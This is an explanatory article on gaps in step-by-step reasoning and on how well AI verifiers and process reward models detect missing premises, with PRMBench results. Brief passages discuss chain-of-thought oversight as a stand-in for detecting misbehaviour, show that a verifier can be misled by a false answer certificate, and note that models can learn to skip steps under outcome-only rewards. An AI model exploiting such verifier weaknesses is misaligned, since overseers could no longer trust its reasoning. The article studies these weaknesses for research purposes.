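# Missing Steps in Reasoning: Why Verifiers Must Fill Gaps, and How Well They Do It

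## What is a missing step, and who checks for it?

Written reasoning almost always leaves out steps. Someone who writes "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4" omits that n = 2k for some whole number k, and that n² is therefore 4k². Most readers fill this in without noticing. Someone checking the argument has to fill it in too, and must also decide whether the missing step follows from what the author wrote or the argument has a hole there. This used to be a problem mostly for teachers, referees and logicians. It is now also a problem in artificial intelligence, because large language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) write long solutions step by step, and other models do much of the checking.

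### Chains, steps and verifiers

A reasoning chain, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, is a sequence of written steps that leads from a problem to an answer or conclusion. What counts as one step is not fully settled. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, mention simple rules that end a step at the end of a sentence or at a blank line. But some models use blank lines very often and others hardly use them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ProcessBench*, ran into this problem when they built a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error. They had a language model divide every solution again into paragraphs that each contain a complete logical step. The division especially matters for finding missing steps, because a method that only compares one paragraph with the next can't detect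 an algebraic jump inside a single paragraph.

A verifier is any person or system that judges whether a reasoning chain, or a step in it, is correct. Automatic verifiers come in three main forms.

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on labelled examples to score each step for correctness. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score of step i as rᵢ = R(p, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁, τᵢ), where p is the problem, τ₁…τᵢ₋₁ are the earlier steps and τᵢ is the step being scored. The model scores the step without using any later ones, and usually returns only a number, with no explanation. To turn scores into verdicts, the user sets a threshold and treats every step below it as wrong.

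The number's meaning depends on how the steps were labeled. Some developers label a step by whether it is correct in itself. Others label it by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer, which is cheaper because nobody has to read the steps. Under the second method, a step with a gap can get full marks if those solutions usually reach the right answer.

A critic model is a general language model prompted to check a reasoning chain step by step. In Zheng and colleagues' setup, the prompt contains the problem and the entire solution in numbered paragraphs, and the model must return the number of the earliest faulty paragraph, or −1 if it finds none. Unlike a PRM that only outputs scores, a critic can write out its reasoning before it answers.

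A judge is a language model that gives one verdict or grade on a whole solution, such as "correct" or six marks out of seven. Usage varies, and Lee and Hockenmaier treat "critic model" and "LLM-as-a-judge" as synonyms. The same model can do either job, depending on the prompt.

The simplest use for any of these is choosing among answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to the same problem and the user keeps the one with the highest score. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) covers values of N from 8 to 128. A PRM scores each step, so the user also needs a rule for combining the step scores into one. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well PRMs detect different types of error, multiplied them.

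Developers also use verifiers to train other models, either by filtering the solutions that go into a training set or by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring solutions more likely. A missed gap does more damage in training than in best-of-N selection, because a model rewarded for skipping the hard part will tend to skip it again.

In oversight, one model reads another's written reasoning and flags anything wrong with it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in this role, using physics problems as a stand-in for misbehaviour, which is hard to study on demand.

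### Right answers on broken chains

The easiest way to check a solution is to look only at its final answer. In much of reinforcement learning on mathematics, a small program compares the final number with the answer key and assigns the reward. Outcome reward models give a complete solution a single score, and they often learn from labels that record only whether the final answer matched.

Bad reasoning can reach a correct answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the example of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. They examined solutions with correct answers from a small model and sorted the faults into six types. One type is the "Miracle Step" of the title, where the right value suddenly appears after a muddled derivation that doesn't lead to it. The most common type, with 34 of the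 131 faults, was carrying out an operation without checking its preconditions, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero.

This happens much more often on harder problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts working for Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% at grade-school level, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. Open models from 2024 and earlier wrote those solutions. The best figure for recent frontier models probably comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. That figure is somewhat uncertain because the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases.

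*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied documents, reports that 49.5% of chains with at least one step unfaithful to the source still reach the correct answer. The figures above instead give the share of solutions with correct answers that contain a fault. The physics figure comparable to the one in *GRACE* is 22%, since 24 of the 107 faulty solutions reach the correct answer.

Verifiers can end up checking the answer instead of the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the reference answer, certified as correct, and warned them that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. The models then caught about 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions with wrong answers. There was no evidence of improvement on faulty solutions with right answers, where the estimate was a drop of 8 points, with an interval from −20 to +3. In a second test, with seven of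 the models, the researchers certified each wrong-answer solution's own answer as correct. The share of these solutions that the models flagged was 66 points lower than with the truthful certificate, although the reasoning was unchanged. A verifier that has been told the answer can therefore seem much better at following arguments than it is.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates validity, whether the written chain is sound reasoning, from faithfulness, whether it reflects what the model relied on internally. Checking for missing steps tests validity. A chain with no gaps might still be a poor record of how the model got its answer.

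### Two kinds of omission

An inferable omission is a missing step that a reader can work out from the text and accepted background knowledge. For example, "The shop closed at six and it's half past, so we can't buy bread there" omits the fact that closed shops don't sell bread. Similarly, "3(x + 2) = 21, so x = 5" omits the line x + 2 = 7.

A missing premise is a condition or assumption that a step needs but that is neither stated nor derivable from the context. For example, "The shop closes at six and the drive takes twenty minutes, so we'll get there in time" depends on leaving before 5:40, which is not stated. Similarly, someone who writes "x² = 2x, so x = 2" has divided by x, which is valid only if x is not zero, and zero is the other solution.

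Whether a gap is an inferable omission or a missing premise depends on the context. If the problem had defined x as the side length of a square field, any reader could work out that x is not zero, so the same line would contain an inferable omission and no missing premise. A verifier that looks only at the line cannot tell which kind of gap it contains.

Both kinds of missing step differ from a false statement. "3(x + 2) = 21, so x + 2 = 8" is wrong, and no added step would make it right. Both also differ from a redundant step, which is in a way the opposite fault. Song and colleagues describe redundancy as a chain that goes from A to C to B when it could go straight from A to B, so C can be removed without harm.

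In practice, missing steps and false steps overlap. "x² = 2x, so x = 2" is false if it claims to list every solution, because it omits the premise that x ≠ 0. Song and colleagues put missing conditions in a separate category, prerequisite sensitivity, but they also mention omitted constraints as a cause of false steps. Zheng and colleagues counted "completeness errors" among the reasons a step can be wrong, but did not require their annotators to identify the type of each error, because they considered such classification intractable.

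Lee and Hockenmaier call a reasoning step valid if it contains no errors, for instance if it follows from what came before, and coherent if the earlier steps satisfy its preconditions. Their example of an incoherent step is "Next, we add 42 to 16" when no earlier step has explained where 42 came from. If an inferable step is deleted from a correct chain, the next step becomes incoherent but stays valid, because it can still be deduced eventually. A missing premise, however, damages validity. Two verifiers could therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about an inferable omission, because one checks for coherence and the other only for validity.

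### A formal definition, and what it leaves open

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on the worked solutions that developers use to train language models, contains a formal definition of a gap, under the name "Thought Leap". Write the chain as s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the question. Let V be a completeness function that takes two adjacent steps and returns True if the transition between them is "sufficiently detailed and logically sound", and False otherwise. A Thought Leap exists between sₖ and sₖ₊₁ wherever V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is False. Some sequence of one or more steps s′₁, …, s′ⱼ is then missing between them, and it must meet three conditions:

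1. The transition into the missing sequence is complete: V(sₖ, s′₁) = True.
2. Every transition inside it is complete: V(s′ᵢ, s′ᵢ₊₁) = True for each i from 1 to j − 1.
3. The transition out of it is complete: V(s′ⱼ, sₖ₊₁) = True.

For "3(x + 2) = 21, so x = 5", inserting x + 2 = 7 fills the gap. The second condition adds no requirement here because only one step is inserted.

The original line has a leap for a child new to algebra, but for anyone who does algebra daily it was fine, and V was True all along. The definition relates gaps to repairs once V is given, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a transition is sufficiently detailed. The paper treats the solutions in an existing dataset, ScaleQuestMath, as complete rather than computing V. It splits them at blank lines, deletes one to three steps from most of them, and counts a leap wherever it removed a step. This is a reasonable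 way to get 588,000 examples for training a model to find and restore missing steps, but it makes ScaleQuestMath's level of detail the standard. Removing a superfluous step therefore still counts as creating a leap, and an original solution is treated as complete even if it has a real hole.

The definition also fits inferable omissions much better than missing premises, because it assumes that a valid step exists to fill the gap. One can insert "x is not zero" between x² = 2x and x = 2, but if nothing in the problem supports it, the transition into the inserted line is unsound and the first condition fails.

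People who have to judge which steps are sufficient disagree. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one team of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in an explanation, and another team marked it as unnecessary. Instructions to verifiers also differ. Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted proof as an error merely because the justification is incomplete. A prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists "skipping or jumping over intermediate steps" among the flaws to look for, even when the final answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and justifications as errors only if they affect the solution's validity. A correct solution that skips a routine proof could therefore pass under one set of rules and fail under another.

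### Precision, recall and F1

Once somebody has labeled each step as correct or faulty, we can score a verifier by counting. Suppose a set of chains contains 100 steps, 10 of them faulty, and a verifier marks 8 steps as wrong. Of those 8, 6 are faulty and 2 are correct steps, which we call false alarms.

Recall, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of the real faults that the verifier catches, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of the steps it flags that are really faulty, here 6 out of 8, or 75%. Either is easy to raise at the expense of the other. A verifier that marks all 100 steps as wrong catches all 10 faults, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is 10%.

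F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it stays low if either one is low. The careful verifier above gets 67%, and the one that marks everything gets 18%. An ordinary average would have given the latter 55%.

The score depends on which class one counts. The same calculation for *correct* steps gives the careful verifier 97%, mostly because correct steps are so common. Song and colleagues therefore build their overall score from both the F1 on correct steps and the F1 on erroneous ones.

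Zheng and colleagues define F1 slightly differently, as the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. This score is low if either accuracy is low. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, one of the critic models they tested, passed every sound solution to grade-school problems but found the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones. Its F1 was 26.8, while an ordinary average would have been about 58.

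## Why must a verifier supply what the text leaves out?

Precision, recall and F1 can be computed only after someone has decided which steps are faulty. This takes more than reading the step, because people leave out much of what their arguments rest on. Aristotle noticed this in speeches. He wrote that a speaker can show that the athlete Doreius has won a contest with a crown for a prize just by saying that he won at the Olympics. Everybody knows that Olympic winners get crowns, so the hearer adds that fact.

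Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Almost all real arguments seem to be enthymemes. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* reports that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those sampled from calls to radio talk shows. Some of the rest may be bad arguments, but it's hard to believe that more than nine in ten arguments are bad.

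### The search for an addition

Let s be the step being checked and P the reasons the writer gives for it. Let G be the context, which is everything the writer may rely on, including the problem, the earlier steps (including P) and the knowledge assumed in the setting, such as school algebra in a mathematics competition. A set of statements entails s if s must be true whenever all of them are true.

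P alone rarely entails s. The verifier therefore has to look for an addition A such that P and A together entail s, and then ask whether A is stated in the problem, is common knowledge, or can be derived by a reader. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) similarly defines an argument as enthymematic if its explicit premises don't entail its conclusion. The paper distinguishes two kinds of addition, facts about the subject and conditionals that license the move from premises to conclusion.

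Three verdicts are possible:

- A is given, is common knowledge, or follows from G by a derivation that the reader can easily supply. The omission is harmless and the step passes.
- A may well be true, but showing it takes real work that nobody has done on the page. The step is incomplete, and the author owes a justification.
- A is false, or G leaves open whether it is true and the author has no right to assume it. The step fails.

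Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1993, is an example of the second verdict. It had a significant gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair, working with Richard Taylor, as *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2021) recounts. During that year, the theorem had been neither proved nor shown to be false.

Accepting a step is in one respect easier than rejecting it, because a single allowed addition is enough to accept it. If one addition fails, another might still work. To be sure that a step fails, the verifier needs a counterexample, meaning a case in which everything in G is true and s is false. A verifier that has found neither an allowed addition nor a counterexample should label the step "incomplete".

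### Two worked examples

The usual proof that √2 is irrational includes the line "n² is even, so n is even". Suppose the problem says that n is a whole number. The only stated reason is that n² is even. Adding "the square of every odd number is odd" closes the gap, because n² would then be odd if n were odd. Since n² is even, n must be even.

The verifier now has to check the addition. Every odd number has the form 2k + 1 for some whole number k, and

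(2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1,

which is odd. So the addition is derivable in one line and the omission is harmless. Another verifier might reach for a different fact, that a prime which divides a product must divide one of the factors. Applied to the prime 2 and the product n × n, it gives the same result. The two verifiers have filled the gap differently and both are right to pass the step.

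It matters here that n is a whole number. If n could be any real number, n = √2 would be a counterexample, because its square is 2 and √2 is not even. The exact property matters too. "n² is divisible by 4, so n is divisible by 4" looks like the same sort of step, but its missing premise is false, as n = 2 shows. A verifier that passes steps because they resemble familiar ones will probably pass this invalid step along with the valid one.

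The second example is "x² = 3x, so x = 3", given in answer to "Which real numbers x satisfy x² = 3x?" As with x² = 2x earlier, the writer has divided by x, so the obvious assumption to add is "x is not 0".

The problem doesn't state that x is nonzero, and nobody can derive it, because x = 0 satisfies x² = 3x. No other added premise can justify the step to x = 3, because it would also have to exclude zero, which the problem allows. The step therefore fails, and the writer has lost a solution. A sound version would go from x² − 3x = 0 to x(x − 3) = 0, and so to x = 0 or x = 3. It also relies on an unstated premise, that a product of real numbers is zero only if one of the factors is zero, but this premise is harmless.

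The mistake is the implied claim that 3 is the only solution. Putting 3 back into the equation would not have revealed it, because 3 is a solution and the check gives 9 = 9.

### The filler that closes every gap

A verifier can always fill the gap between a premise and a conclusion by adding a conditional that links them. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives a small example, in which r stands for "the weather report predicts rain" and u for "take an umbrella". On its own r doesn't entail u, but it does once we add "if r then u".

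The same recipe makes "the weather report predicts rain, so you should sell your car" a valid argument if we add the premise "if the weather report predicts rain, you should sell your car". In general, adding "if P then s" makes any s follow from any P. A verifier that accepts a step whenever it finds a premise that makes the step follow will therefore accept every step.

Feng and Hunter's system requires more than this. A language model proposes one to three intermediate statements, other software translates them into logic, and a solver (a program that tests logical formulas) checks whether the claim now follows. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid repeating the claim, which should discourage the trivial filler. But the solver still tests only entailment, so a false statement can pass as easily as a true one.

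Banning additions of the form "if P then s" would not solve the problem. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, rejects a blanket ban because some enthymemes legitimately need such a premise. Suppose a contract says that the price drops by a tenth if the goods arrive late. The argument "the goods arrived late, so the price drops by a tenth" is missing the premise "if the goods arrived late, the price drops by a tenth". Adding that premise is fine because the contract supports it. A verifier should therefore judge such an addition by whether it has support of its own.

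Hitchcock points out that any successful addition has to entail "if P then s". The trivial filler is thus the weakest addition that works, and checking it amounts to checking the original step again. In the equation example, "if x² = 3x then x = 3" is true of every real number except 0, so among real numbers it is equivalent to "x is not 0". But "x is not 0" shows a reader what to look for in the problem, while the conditional only restates the faulty step.

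Hitchcock finds something more informative by generalising. He takes the conditional, replaces the terms that occur on both sides with variables, and looks for counterexamples. For Doreius this gives "everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest", which people can check without knowing anything about Doreius. For the umbrella it gives something like "anyone who hears a forecast of rain should take an umbrella", and someone who is staying in all day is a counterexample. The original argument may still be good advice, but it needs the further premise that the listener is going out.

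### Carroll's regress

If gaps are dangerous, one might ask writers to put everything on the page, including the rule that takes them from the premises to the conclusion. In 1895 Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed that nobody could ever meet this demand. The Tortoise picks two statements and a conclusion from Euclid's first proposition:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
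- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise agrees, as long as Achilles writes C down, but still doesn't accept Z, because someone could accept A, B and C without seeing that they lead to Z. So Achilles has to add (D) "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true", then E in the same way. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

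Statement C is the trivial filler. *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?* (Grennan, 1994) explains the regress without the Tortoise. Anyone who says "A, so B" is committed to the inference claim "if A then B". Adding that claim as a premise produces a new argument, "A; if A then B; so B", which has its own inference claim, so some inference claim always stays implicit.

According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. A common response, which Hitchcock traces to Peirce and Ryle, is to separate premises from the rules by which people reason. On Ryle's view, someone who says "today is Monday, so tomorrow is Tuesday" is following the principle "if today is Monday, tomorrow is Tuesday", not using it as a premise.

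Verifiers need some version of this distinction. A verifier can reasonably demand that the text state "x is not 0", or at least look for it, since it may be false in a given problem. But demanding a written premise that A and "if A then B" together yield B is unreasonable, because a verifier must be able to apply that rule itself, and reading the rule won't help one that can't.

### Charity, and what it can't settle

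Readers can usually fill a gap in more than one way, so they need a policy for choosing. Textbooks on argument commonly recommend the principle of charity, which is to assume that the writer is reasonable and choose the missing step that makes the best argument.

Hitchcock's examples show why this is sensible. Some people argue that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. We could credit them with the premise that if one thing is no more dangerous than another, both should have the same legal status. That premise is easy to refute. If cycling is as dangerous as driving, then driving should need no licence, because cycling needs none. It seems fairer to limit the premise to recreational drugs.

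The right filler also depends on facts that may not be on the page. Robert Ennis, a philosopher who wrote about unstated assumptions, told Hitchcock about a drive to Detroit airport during which he said, "The sign says 'Chicago', so we should turn right there." He was right, though it sounds like a mistake, because they were on the I-96 motorway and wanted to join the I-94, which the Chicago sign pointed to. At the airport exit on the I-94, following a sign to Chicago would have been wrong.

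But charity can easily go too far. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Trudy Govier warns that the wish to be polite and fair may lead us to rework someone else's argument. In verification, this can turn a faulty step into a sound one that the author never wrote. A charitable reader of "x² = 3x, so x = 3" may well assume that the writer meant x to be nonzero. That assumption makes the step valid, but the answer still omits the solution x = 0. Charity is useful for choosing which addition to test, but whether the addition is allowed depends on the problem and on what is true.

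Nor can a verifier usually tell what the writer was thinking. Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, distinguishes three kinds of gap by what the mathematician has in mind or has done, in definitions that Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, quotes:

- There is an inferential gap if the sequence of statements the mathematician has in mind is not a proof.
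- There is an enthymematic gap if the mathematician does not explicitly state the whole sequence.
- There is an untraversed gap if the mathematician has not tried to verify directly that each statement follows from earlier ones by a basic inference.

Three writers could write "n² is even, so n is even" for different reasons. One has worked out the proof and omits it to save space. Another remembers the result but has never checked it. A third wrongly believes that whatever divides n² also divides n, and so has no valid proof in mind. The text is the same in all three cases, and a verifier should pass it because the missing step is easy to derive. The third writer's misconception will show only later, perhaps in a line about divisibility by 4.

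Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about refereeing and found that they often leave gaps in proofs on purpose and that referees limit certain kinds, though mathematicians don't always agree on how big a gap may be.

### Should a verifier judge only what is written?

There are reasonable arguments for not filling gaps at all. A verifier that fills them may credit the author with work the verifier did, or may fill them wrongly. A verifier that passes a step only if the written text entails it avoids both mistakes and gives writers a reason to be explicit.

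Such a verifier would reject too much, including Aristotle's argument about Doreius and more than nine-tenths of the arguments in Hitchcock's samples. It would reject both "n² is even, so n is even" and "x² = 3x, so x = 3", without being able to tell that the first omission is harmless and the second loses a solution. It would also reject much of ordinary mathematics. Hamami objects to the rule that a proof has a gap wherever it lacks an explicit formal derivation, because under that rule most ordinary proofs have gaps, including ones that mathematicians regard as complete.

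An experiment with language models supports this. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for additions with a language model and a logic solver. With the search switched off, the share of reasoning chains that passed fell from 45.2% to 3.3% on puzzles made of small sets of facts and rules, from 25.3% to 2.9% on biomedical questions and from 15.2% to 0.6% on tax-law questions. The final answers were right in 76% to 81% of cases. A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and some chains failed because the software couldn't translate them into logic, so the pass rates don't show how many chains were faulty. But about 97% or more of the chains failed without the search, and it seems very unlikely that so many were faulty.

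Hitchcock objects to gap-filling on different grounds, arguing that there is usually no gap. When people reason to themselves, they aren't aware of leaving out a premise, and they can't be doing it to spare an audience. In his view, the conclusion about Doreius already follows from the stated premise because of what the words mean and how the world is, so adding a premise to make it follow logically is wasted effort. Paglieri (2016), in *Don't worry, be gappy!*, similarly holds that gaps in arguments are typically unproblematic.

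This may be right about what an argument is, but it changes little for the verifier. Hitchcock still wants the evaluator to find a generalisation that covers the argument and check that it has no counterexamples. For "x² = 3x, so x = 3", that means noticing that the equation also holds when x = 0. Whether we call the condition x ≠ 0 a missing premise or a limit on a rule, the text doesn't state it, so the verifier has to supply it.

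The opposite policy, passing every step that *can* be derived from the context, fails just as badly. Hamami's example is the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread among large numbers. Mathematicians have derived it from basic axioms in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every inference. Under this policy, a "proof" that stated only the axioms and the theorem would have no gap, so the first of the three verdicts requires a derivation that the reader can *easily* supply.

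It is hard to say exactly how easy the missing steps must be to fill in. Hamami considers the suggestion that a good proof is one that people can routinely turn into a formal derivation, and replies that in practice this is almost never routine. The standard also changes over time. For about two thousand years, readers of Euclid accepted inferences from diagrams that many mathematicians now count as gaps. In the proposition that Carroll's Tortoise quotes from, for example, Euclid draws two circles that cross but never shows that they must.

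## How is sensitivity to missing prerequisites measured?

If mathematicians disagree about which gaps are acceptable, a fair set of bad ones for testing verifiers is hard to collect. Researchers can instead introduce flaws into correct solutions on purpose, so that they know where the flaws are. Song and colleagues built PRMBench this way. Its 6,216 test items fall into nine categories, one of which, prerequisite sensitivity, covers missing premises.

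They define a missing prerequisite as a flaw in which "critical premises, assumptions, or necessary conditions are absent", leading to logical gaps, incomplete reasoning or biased conclusions. They add that a solver who encounters a missing condition should split the problem into cases or investigate further, and will go wrong by continuing with the standard method. "x² = 3x, so x = 3" fits this description because the solver never considers x = 0.

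The definition of a missing prerequisite covers only harmful omissions. A harmless jump such as "3(x + 2) = 21, so x = 5" counts as a correct step, so flagging it is a false alarm. To score well, a verifier must both notice gaps and judge which ones matter, and a bad score doesn't show which of these it failed to do.

### Planting a missing condition

Song and colleagues took only the fully correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step solutions to math problems with human labels for the steps. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite them to contain a specified kind of error, using a separate prompt for each kind. GPT-4o had to return the question (altered or not), the new steps, a list of the steps it had modified, a list of the steps that were now wrong, and a reason, so the same model wrote the errors and labeled them.

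The paper gives the full prompt only for redundancy errors. However, the instructions for its human checkers cover every kind of error, and the redundancy section matches the prompt almost word for word. The section on missing prerequisites repeats the definition above and ends by saying to introduce "such missing condition errors", so GPT-4o probably received much the same text.

A filter then removed outputs that broke the required format, but it did not check the mathematics. Five volunteers, each with a bachelor's degree or equivalent, reviewed 10% of the items across the whole benchmark. They judged whether someone might plausibly write the altered solution, whether it was wrong, and whether it was wrong in the intended way. Over 92% of the items passed, and over 98% differed from the original. There is no separate figure for the prerequisite category, but if it is typical, up to about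 60 of its 756 items could be defective.

Those 756 items average 12.7 steps, 2.5 of them erroneous, and the first error comes at step 6.2 on average. A typical item has more than one faulty step, usually because later steps build on the first error.

The paper prints one prerequisite item in full. The original problem is to find all x such that |x − 3| = 5, and the solution correctly gives x = 8 and x = −2. GPT-4o changed the equation to (√(x − 3))² = 5 and added an opening step describing the new equation as a special form of |x − 3| = 5. The rest of the solution is unchanged and still ends with x = 8 and x = −2.

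Only 8 is right. Squaring √(x − 3) gives x − 3, so the new equation requires x − 3 = 5. For x = −2, the square root would be √(−5), which is not a real number. The missing condition is that x − 3 can't be negative. Ignoring it adds a false solution, unlike in "x² = 3x, so x = 3", where the writer ignored a condition and lost a solution.

It is less clear which step is at fault. Every x that satisfies the new equation also satisfies |x − 3| = 5, so moving to the absolute value is valid as long as one checks the candidates at the end. A reader who takes this view would accept the opening step and object only to the final list of solutions. GPT-4o's explanation identifies both the step and the list as errors. A verifier could also find the error by putting −2 back into the equation, without noticing any missing condition.

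### Working out a PRM-Score

To score a verifier, Song and colleagues compare its verdict on each step with the label. They then calculate

PRM-Score = w₁ × F1 (erroneous steps) + w₂ × F1 (correct steps).

The paper doesn't state the weights of the two F1 scores, only that they were chosen to separate the models as much as possible. The detailed results are consistent with equal weights. In the prerequisite category, for instance, GPT-4o has an F1 of 38.3 on erroneous steps and 86.8 on correct ones, which average to 62.55, and its published score is 62.5. The results are also consistent with pooling the steps of all the solutions, which makes long solutions count for more than short ones.

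Ten solutions of the category's average length have 127 steps, of which 25 are wrong and 102 are correct. If a verifier catches 10 of the errors and raises 8 false alarms, it misses 15 errors and correctly passes 94 steps.

- On erroneous steps, precision is 10/18 and recall is 10/25, so F1 is 46.5.
- On correct steps, precision is 94/109 and recall is 94/102, so F1 is 89.1.
- The PRM-Score is (46.5 + 89.1)/2 = 67.8.

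The same calculation for some other verifiers gives the following.

| Verifier | Errors caught (of 25) | False alarms (of 102) | F1, erroneous steps | F1, correct steps | PRM-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.1 | 44.5 |
| Flags every step | 25 | 102 | 32.9 | 0 | 16.4 |
| Flags 25 steps at random | about 5 | about 20 | 19.7 | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| Catches 10 errors | 10 | 8 | 46.5 | 89.1 | 67.8 |
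| Catches 18 errors | 18 | 8 | 70.6 | 92.6 | 81.6 |

A verifier that does nothing scores 44.5, which makes it look much better than it is. It has the same F1 on correct steps as the verifier that catches 10 errors, so the two differ only in the other half of the score.

Song and colleagues give 50 as the score for random guessing. That is correct for a guesser who flags as many steps as there are errors, whatever the share of errors, but one who tosses a coin for each step would score only about 45 here. Either way, a verifier that scores in the low fifties can hardly tell faulty steps from sound ones.

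### What the tests found

The researchers tested PRMs and language models prompted as critics. They gave the critics two worked examples and told them to judge each step independently, scoring its validity between −1 and +1. The prompt didn't mention missing conditions. These instructions may have made missing conditions harder to detect, since detecting one often requires comparing a step with the problem or with earlier steps.

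The table shows the average PRM-Scores for eight categories. "Open" models have published weights, and "proprietary" models are available only through a company's service. The last column gives the share of erroneous steps that the proprietary models caught.

| Error category | Humans | Open PRMs | Open critics | Proprietary critics | Caught by proprietary critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisites | 81.6 | 54.4 | 51.2 | 61.6 | 35.4% |
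| Redundancy | 80.2 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 64.6 | 50.2% |
| Circular logic | 81.7 | 52.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 46.1% |
| Deceptive statements | 82.1 | 59.5 | 54.5 | 65.6 | 45.0% |
| Statements contrary to fact | 84.8 | 61.5 | 56.4 | 72.4 | 62.5% |
| Contradictions between steps | 85.0 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 68.6 | 73.6% |
| Rules from the wrong domain | 81.3 | 56.3 | 58.5 | 70.4 | 80.7% |
| Overconfident false claims | 86.1 | 64.2 | 58.2 | 70.7 | 63.5% |

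The proprietary models score lowest on missing prerequisites, though only by 0.4 points. The other two groups do slightly worse on redundancy and circular logic than on missing prerequisites. By PRM-Score alone, missing prerequisites are among the three hardest kinds of error, and the order within those three doesn't mean much.

The catch rates separate the categories more clearly. The proprietary models caught only about a third of the erroneous steps in the prerequisite category, but at least 45% in every other category. They accepted 87% of the correct steps, so they flagged few steps of either kind. Some open critics flagged almost nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 99.9% of the correct steps and caught 3.3% of the erroneous ones, which gave it a score of 47.4.

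Song and colleagues also report a "First" score, which seems to be the share of items in which the model caught the first erroneous step. Three proprietary models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.0, were run on the full test. In the prerequisite category, they caught on average 34.8% of first errors and 36.1% of all erroneous steps. In each of the other seven categories, they did better on first errors than on all erroneous steps, by 1 to 11 points. The prerequisite difference is small, but we would expect it if models often miss the step where a condition is dropped and flag an error only when a later line looks wrong.

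DeepSeek-R1 had the highest prerequisite score, at 63.3, followed by GPT-4o at 62.5. This lead is only weak evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is better, because the researchers tested it and OpenAI's o1-mini on just 394 of the benchmark's items to save money. About 48 of those would have been prerequisite items.

The average for open PRMs is also somewhat doubtful. Skywork-PRM-7B has the highest score among them in this category in the main results, 60.9, but scores only 36.8 in the detailed results, where it catches 76% of the erroneous steps and wrongly flags 71% of the correct ones. Perhaps the two sets of results used different thresholds. Using the detailed figures for both Skywork models lowers the average from 54.4 to 50.9, which is about chance.

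Song and colleagues presented PRMBench at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025, but the newest model they tested, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January of that year. The scores therefore show what verifiers could do in early 2025 and are little evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do.

### How far to trust the prerequisite score

Because a missing step can't be labeled, the label has to go on a step that is present, usually the one that needed the missing condition or one that follows from it. Often more than one choice is defensible. If the label is on step 4 and a verifier detects the gap but flags step 5, it is scored with one missed error and one false alarm, which is worse than if it had detected nothing. Scores may therefore understate how well verifiers detect gaps, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing how often this happens.

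Many of the planted faults may also not strictly be omissions. In the printed example, GPT-4o created the "missing" condition by *adding* a step with a dubious claim about how two equations are related, so a verifier can object to the claim itself. The general instructions in the printed prompt let GPT-4o modify the question, adjust steps or introduce new ones, but don't mention deleting any.

Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. In the printed example for contradictions between steps, the altered step begins with "Incorrectly substitute", which nobody making a real mistake would write. The prerequisite example has no such giveaway, but it is only one of 756 items. GPT-4o also both wrote the errors and took the test, so it might recognise its own errors or have the same blind spots in both roles. I would therefore not rely on its exact rank.

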